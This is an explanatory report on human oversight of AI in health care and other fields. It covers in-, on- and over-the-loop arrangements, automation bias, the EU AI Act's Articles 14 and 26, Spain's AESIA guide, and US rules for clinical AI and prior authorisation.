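# Human oversight of AI in health, education, the economy and security

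## What counts as human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned task of monitoring the system while it is in use and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. The person assigned may be a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a scan, a hiring manager who sets aside an automated interview score, or an engineer who monitors a month of results and switches the system off when they drift. Many of these people are reviewers, who check individual outputs and can accept, change or reject them. A reviewer who decides against an output overrides it. The provider that makes the system and the deployer that uses it together decide much that the reviewer cannot, such as what the screen shows and how much time the reviewer has for each case.

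Human oversight is a legal duty in some settings. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system, meaning one whose use carries the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The definition of oversight is less settled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that twenty researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law developed from a 2025 seminar. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

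Oversight must be deliberate, which means that an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong dose on a screen helps the patient, but this does not count as oversight. Overseers can intervene by overriding a single output, halting the process, referring a case to someone more senior or sending the system back for retraining. To do so, they need to be able to recognise a fault and have the authority to act on it.

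Scholars disagree about whether failed oversight still counts as oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight by its goal, so under their wording an inattentive overseer still performs oversight, but badly. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) count a person as an overseer only if they have systematic preparation and are in a position to watch consciously and reduce the system's risks substantially. Both also signed the Gaube paper, so these are hardly rival camps. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, makes a similar distinction with two adjectives. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The broader usage of Gaube and colleagues is more convenient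 for measuring oversight, since it leaves open whether a given arrangement works.

### In, on and over the loop

Most discussion of oversight relies on the metaphor of a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three traditions behind the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation, the human was a user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was a person who had to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning it was anyone whose feedback helped to train the model. The machine-learning sense still causes confusion because a computer scientist would describe an annotator who labels training images as "in the loop", even though the annotator does not oversee anything.

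A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that could choose targets and use force only when a human commanded it.

Baum and Laux replace the spatial picture with a causal one, in which the human in the loop is a gate that no decision passes until the person acts, and the human on the loop is a switch that can stop a decision that would otherwise take effect. An older scale of automation levels obscures this difference by placing the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. An overworked reviewer at a gate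 builds up a backlog or starts signing without reading, while one at a switch lets errors through.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop) and reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop). It also brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so a person can control the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law.

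"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator (the PDPC), uses it as a synonym for "on the loop" and gives the example of a driver who changes a navigation system's route because of congestion. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, distinguishes the two terms. It describes a person over the loop as having strategic oversight without fine control, and perhaps less information to act on. The PDPC framework also has a category for no oversight, "human out of the loop", which covers systems such as automatic product recommendations that nobody can override. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human in command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as ultimate human authority over a system, even one that runs autonomously.

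### Three layers, three aims and a head scan

Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's relation to single decisions, but some harms can't be recognized from a single decision. If a system misses disease more often in one group of patients, each miss looks like an ordinary error to the doctor who sees it. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight checks aggregate results over time so that people can change, limit or withdraw the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

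Their main worked example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The task is to find an acute haemorrhage quickly and report it, and the risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and needless treatment. The tool marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage, moves suspect scans up the radiologist's worklist and may draft the report. It does worse on scans blurred by movement, on patients who have had surgery, and where calcium deposits make the scan harder to interpret. A change of scanner or patient population can also cause errors.

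| Layer | Who oversees | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | The images, the patient's history and earlier scans; the tool's flag, score and highlighted region | Ignore or override the output, change the report, reorder the worklist, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after a software update, usually weekly or monthly | Limit the tool to certain patients, change the interface or protocol, retrain the model, suspend its use |
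| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event reports, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

In this scheme, the reporting radiologist is both the tool's user and its real-time overseer. She is in the loop for the report, which does not go out without her signature. She is on the loop for the worklist, because the tool reorders it by itself and she can only change the order back. The difference matters when the tool misses a bleed, because the scan gets no priority and she cannot correct the miss until she opens the scan.

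Suppose she does open it and sees the blood. She overrides the tool and calls the neurosurgeons, which helps that patient, but she can't tell whether the miss was a fluke. If she files it as a discrepancy and the hospital's logs are complete, the safety team may find that such misses cluster on scans from one machine and suspend the tool there. If the pattern points to a fault in the product, the vendor and the regulator also need to know. If she corrects the report without filing a discrepancy, the people in the other layers of oversight won't learn of the miss.

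Gaube and colleagues also rank the possible aims of oversight by difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the CT room, that might mean reading the scan unaided because the images never reached the AI server. Error detection is harder because the tool is running and looks normal, and the radiologist must notice that a particular output is wrong. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether she has the skill to detect it and whether the remedy works. One measure of error detection is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects.

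A reviewer could reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting every output, but that would make the tool useless. The most demanding aim of oversight, synergy, is for the person to intervene on wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that the pair does better than either could alone. Synergy requires both a high catch rate and a low false-override rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Oversight at this level has to reduce the risks the overseer introduces as well as those from the machine.

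### Errors of judgement and errors of the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual division into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission when she reports a calcium deposit as blood because the tool marked it, and an error of omission when she misses a bleed because the tool did not mark it.

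Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated recommendation even when it is better than one's own judgement. Human factors researchers use an older, related term, "disuse" of automation, and often trace it to false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed forty false warnings may also dismiss a real one.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a generative model that has no basis in its sources or in fact. For example, a model drafting a radiology report might compare today's scan with an earlier one that the patient never had. Misinformation is a broader term for any false information that a system produces or repeats, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

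Biased training data are data whose gaps, labels or past decisions lead a system to treat some groups worse than others. If a speech recogniser was trained on few speakers with a foreign accent, it will get more of their words wrong, and a hiring system that scores the transcripts will give those applicants lower scores. The PDPC warns that virtually no dataset is completely unbiased, so an organisation has to find out how its own data are biased.

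### Why presence is not control

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial process control faced the difficulties of oversight long before AI. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed, but automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when taking over, just when something unusual has gone wrong. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour.

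Training does not solve the problem that an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought operators could at most judge whether the decisions were broadly acceptable. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

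A radiologist is better placed than Bainbridge's operator to check an AI tool, as long as she can read the scan without it. She can lose that independence over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to see danger in patients the way the system does. The clinician can still override an alert, but their judgement is no longer fully independent of the system they are meant to check.

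The organisation and the equipment can also hinder oversight. According to the European Union paper, operators may be reluctant to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Others want to intervene but lack the means. Boeing built software into the 737 MAX that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser, and assumed that pilots would deal with anything outside its routine operation. When the software unexpectedly pushed the nose down, pilots with too little training and too little understanding of the software struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

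A person in that position may still take the blame. Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame to protect the technology, as the front of a car absorbs damage to protect the driver. The label "human in the loop" can also protect the technology's public image. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that writers attach it to decision systems to suggest they are safe when nobody has shown that they are, much as "greenwashing" suggests care for the environment.

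Baum and Laux argue that an employee who must approve every decision, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but provides no oversight. A colleague who has the time to watch the system and the authority to stop it may protect people better, even without approving any decisions.

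## What does general AI law require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find capable people and give them the authority to oversee the system. Both articles are law, but companies do not have to comply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

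### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, as summarized in INNOQ's *Annex III*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring and health care), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk of harm and registering it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer does not affect a system's classification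 under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. The Act does not cover military uses.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products under Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

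The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. One unit on the market by then is enough to exempt all later units of the same design, so a provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

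The oversight duty for AI in products may also narrow or move into product law. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

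The first of the five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants must therefore account for a recruiter who treats the ranking as the decision. Oversight is partly meant to address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

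Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where technically feasible, the provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that displays the evidence next to the score. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second official check every refusal. The provider has to identify that measure before putting the system on the market, perhaps without having seen the office where people will follow it.

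Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the examples below, a hypothetical official checks a tool's proposals for aid payments to families.

| Paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The official knows that the tool handles irregular incomes badly, and notices when refusals suddenly rise |
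| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a proposed amount can sway her before she has read the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She enters a different amount, or decides the case unaided |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She suspends the tool, and colleagues process the waiting claims by hand |

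None of the five abilities in Article 14 requires a person to approve each output. An overseer on the loop could have all five, so the Act leaves open the choice between what Baum and Laux call a gate and a switch. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, is stricter. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on video with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 14 requires humans in the loop only for these systems. The second person is more likely to catch the first person's mistake if they check the match separately than if they look at the screen together.

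The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists face and voice recognition for media archives as an example of a system in this category. Oddly, a broadcaster searching old footage for a politician would therefore need two people to confirm a match, while a police force looking for a suspect might need only one. The police can argue more convincingly that their work is urgent, but a false match by the police also does far more damage.

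### The deployer's duty

Only the deployer can decide who may press the stop button that a provider supplies. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why overseers need training. The Act does not specify how much of each is necessary. It sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, although a court could read "support" to include enough time. Deployers also remain free to organise their own staff.

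This duty is separate from the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. The Omnibus softened that rule, so an organisation must now take measures to support its staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that relied on the softer rule when appointing the overseer of a high-risk system would still breach Article 26 if that person lacked the necessary competence.

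Other parts of Article 26 amount to systemic oversight. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

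Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must inform those people. Someone who knows that a system was used in a decision can challenge that decision, which may reveal an error that the assigned overseer missed. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

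Article 26 also requires outside authorisation when police use biometric identification to search recorded material for a particular suspect. A judge, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review, must authorise the search beforehand or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, so a person must still weigh other evidence even where national law has removed the two-person check.

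### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier rule of EU law that names a cognitive bias. The Act names only automation bias, and gives providers no matching duty regarding algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate human error so long as it does not shift power to the machine. A provider that wants to be safe could then design its system so that overseers reject too many outputs. That would raise the catch rate, but also the false-override rate, which would harm the deployer and people whose correct results overseers had overturned.

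The duty also poorly matches the causes of automation bias. Psychologists trace the bias to the interface and the information on the screen, but also to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, and the wording allows it but does not require it.

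Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a duty to notify, and add a paragraph about it to the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met the requirement. They reject the defence that a provider only has to make awareness possible and is not responsible for what an overseer thinks. On their reading, an actual case of automation bias could be evidence of a breach, which can lead to a substantial fine.

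Somebody would then have to prove that automation bias occurred. Psychologists establish the bias by experiment, over many decisions, but a legal case usually concerns only one or a few. A single wrong approval could have many explanations, such as the reviewer weighing the evidence independently and making the same mistake as the system. Recreating the workplace as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard test for susceptibility might help one day, but researchers still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour. That leaves expert testimony about working conditions. A psychologist could, for example, examine what the overseers knew about automation bias or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

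Showing that a reviewer was wrong to follow a system also requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a tool that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the provider's test. The overseer may still look at the candidates and judge the selection fair. With groups this small, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

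The provider's 80% threshold does not bind the overseer, because Article 14 requires her to protect fundamental rights and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. If she lets the selection stand, an investigator cannot easily tell whether she deferred to the machine or disagreed with the threshold. The problem is worse for court decisions, because the only recognised check on a judgment is another legal procedure.

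These objections apply most strongly to a claimant who has a single case and relies on a contested standard of fairness. A regulator with access to logs is in a better position when the correct answer later becomes known, as it often does with a missed bleed on a head scan. Thousands of logged decisions could show whether reviewers make mistakes more often when the system is wrong, although they would not establish what any one reviewer was thinking.

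### Spain's guide and the unfinished standard

Companies have had little official guidance on what to build. The European Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) cover only classification and leave the requirements, including oversight, to later guidelines.

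Spain's AI supervisory agency goes further in its oversight guide (AESIA, 2025), which is not binding but turns Article 14 into features that engineers can build and tasks that managers can schedule. Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether the people checking them notice. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, because someone could act on a deliberate error in live use.

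Forced errors, which a tester plants deliberately, avoid much of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. The tester knows the right answers and can measure how often reviewers catch the errors, instead of guessing at their state of mind. The method suits insulin doses better than interview shortlists, where people may disagree about what counts as an error. It may also overstate how well reviewers perform, since they are likely to be more alert in a test than in their everyday work.

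Article 14 leaves open whether a human should be in the loop or on the loop. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many cases. It advises against a human on the loop, who reverses actions after the system has taken them, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. That is a good reason to avoid after-the-fact review of insulin doses. The advice is weaker as a general rule, because AESIA concedes in its guide that high volumes often make it impossible to approve every action.

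Whichever arrangement a deployer chooses, AESIA wants the system to log both what it proposed and what the person finally did. Without both records, nobody can work out how often reviewers override the system. The guide also calls for a way to switch the system off immediately, a plan for continuing the work without it, and training that ends in an assessment.

The guide is a stopgap until a European technical standard arrives. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. So if the standard accepts a warning in the manual as enough to address automation bias, many providers will presumably do no more. Laux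 and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, so that the measures expected of a provider can change as experiments show what works.

### South Korea, the Council of Europe and US agencies

Other general AI laws also require oversight but specify it in less detail. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI to have people manage and supervise it, and also to manage risks, explain results and protect users. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's five abilities and leaves the details to the science ministry.

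The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, places its duties on the states that join it. Article 8 obliges them to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. It does not require a person to carry out the oversight, and each state can decide what is adequate.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the system's operators, offer those affected a way to appeal and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had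 until April 2026 to comply, twenty months before the EU's first deadline for high-risk systems.

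## What human oversight is required or proposed in health care?

Health care has no single rule on human oversight. In the European Union, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk, so hospitals will have to assign competent overseers under Article 26 of the Act. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The Omnibus has since postponed the rules for AI in medical devices, which gives hospitals more time.

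The United States has no equivalent general law. Its rules come from the medical device regulator, the office that certifies health record software, the Medicare agency and the states, and they depend on what the software does, who uses it and who pays for the care. The human role also varies widely, as these four US deployments show.

| Arrangement | Deployment | Main rule for this kind of use | What the clinician does |
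|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician decides with AI advice | A screening tool for opioid addiction at University of Wisconsin Health | Software can escape device regulation if a professional can review the basis of its advice | Decides whether to act on the advice |
| A clinician signs off an AI draft | Draft replies to patients' messages at UC San Diego Health | California requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages unless a licensed provider reviews them | Edits, sends or discards the draft |
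| AI acts and a clinician reviews later | Viz.ai's stroke alert | The device regulator must authorise the software | Reads the scan after the alert has gone out |
| AI acts alone | LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease | The device regulator must authorise the software | Nothing, unless the tool refers the patient |

### Advice that a clinician can check

The Wisconsin tool uses hospital patients' records to identify those at risk of opioid use disorder. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* describes a study of more than 51,000 adults that compared care before and after the tool's launch. The tool did about as well as clinicians alone at starting specialist consultations. Patients in the AI period also had 47% lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but the study did not fully control for other changes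 over time, so the tool may not have caused the difference.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on the theory that a professional can check its advice. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
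2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and its developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

The head-scan tool described earlier fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how carefully the radiologist checks its results. A program that compares a prescription with a published guideline and shows the relevant passage could meet all four conditions. A model that turns hundreds of variables into a risk score, without showing what raised the score, would have trouble meeting the fourth.

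The exemption in effect replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. This makes sense if doctors do check, but the test for exemption covers only what the software enables and what its developer intends. The developer does not have to find out how often doctors open the explanation or whether it helps them reject bad advice.

Nonbinding FDA guidance deals with part of this problem. It excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, since a doctor with minutes to act has little time to weigh other information. It also recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position and said it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. This applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets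 the other conditions. Developers then don't have to add poor options to make a list, but the doctor has no alternatives to compare with the recommendation.

Generative AI makes the fourth condition harder to apply, because a language model can write a persuasive justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor who reads the justification has not necessarily reviewed the basis of the advice. The FDA is still working out its approach. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the technology's "unique risks" and possible benefits for patients.

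AI software that goes through FDA review rarely has evidence that it improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the agency had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The searches may have missed some trials, but even a large undercount would leave most devices without such evidence. Clearance is therefore not a reason for a hospital to monitor a tool less closely.

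### The end of the model card

Until now, US hospitals have had another source of information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software offering a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These "source attributes" include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and the plan for monitoring it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

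Both duties end on 28 December 2026 under a rule known as HTI-5, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 28 October. ONC presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The rule removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had planned a more sweeping overhaul in December 2025 and scaled it back, according to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it kept the proposal to drop the "model card", its name for the list of facts.

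ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the cards were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely open the cards during care, since a doctor deciding on antibiotics has no time to read 31 facts. But this does not answer the commenters, because systemic oversight depends on people who do have time to read them. A safety team that does not know how well a tool performed in validation has no baseline for judging whether it has become worse.

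Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and at every model update. Large hospital groups have more leverage than small rural hospitals. Vendors that want the FDA's decision-support exemption still have a reason to explain their tools. But the exemption concerns the basis of a recommendation, so a vendor could satisfy it without disclosing who funded the tool or how it will be monitored.

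### Drafts that need a signature

Generative AI has given clinicians the new oversight task of checking text they did not write. Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has applied to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. These clinics must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

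The exception assumes that review makes the warning unnecessary, but the law does not specify how thorough the review must be. If a doctor approves a draft after only a glance, the patient gets no warning and little added protection. Careful review also takes time. When UC San Diego Health gave doctors AI drafts of replies to patients, Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that the doctors spent about a fifth longer reading and no less time replying.

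Another common use is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals often treat these tools as low-risk because the clinician must approve the note. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* calls this approval "a fragile safeguard", because clinicians have to detect omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text may not reveal. A doctor who reads the note can see a wrongly listed drug and question it, but can only notice that a patient's remark about chest pain is missing by remembering it, perhaps after several more consultations.

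*Beyond Time Saved* proposes a low-effort way to find such omissions. For about one note in 20, the clinician would write or dictate a brief version before looking at the AI draft, then compare the two. A clinician who reads the draft first may remember the consultation as the draft describes it. Checking one note in 20 won't protect every patient, but over months it can show what a tool tends to leave out. Clinicians would also check the draft against their own memory of the conversation after complex or emotionally difficult consultations.

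### AI that acts first, or alone

Some tools act before any clinician has looked at their output. In 2018 the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that analyses CT images for signs of a blocked artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. The hospital's usual reading of the scan continues in parallel, and the specialist must still examine the images before deciding on treatment. A false alert wastes the specialist's time, while a patient whose blockage is missed is no worse off than without the software, unless someone takes the absence of an alert as reassurance.

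The FDA went further two months later when it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. In the 900-patient study behind the authorisation, the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild eye disease and 89.5% of those without it.

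About one in eight patients with the disease would therefore receive a negative result, and no reviewer would see the mistake. But the tool can also reach patients who would otherwise go unscreened. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases for a narrow task with two possible outputs. The developer had measured the error rate in advance, and a specialist examines everyone the tool refers. These conditions are much harder to meet for a general medical chatbot, which can give advice on almost anything.

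In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Under the announced terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can act by itself. The state used a programme that lets it relax existing rules for companies testing AI.

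In a trial period of this kind, human review is only a temporary test, and it can miss errors. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. The 250 cases might also include no examples of a rare but dangerous interaction between two drugs. Finding such errors would require continued checks on a random sample and records of what happened to the patients.

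Patients may not want less human involvement. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed since.

### Insurers' refusals and the Medicare pilot

Many US insurers require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Several states require a person to make some or all decisions to refuse approval. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify care as not medically necessary. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's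 medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

These laws deliberately require human involvement only in denials, because a wrongful denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. Arizona's law has the strictest wording on how the person must decide, but proving that a director's judgement was not independent would raise the same difficulties as proving automation bias. State insurance laws also don't cover many patients, including those in traditional Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people.

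Since 1 January 2026, Medicare has run a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which requires prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an estimate of 207,500 patients covered in the first year. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

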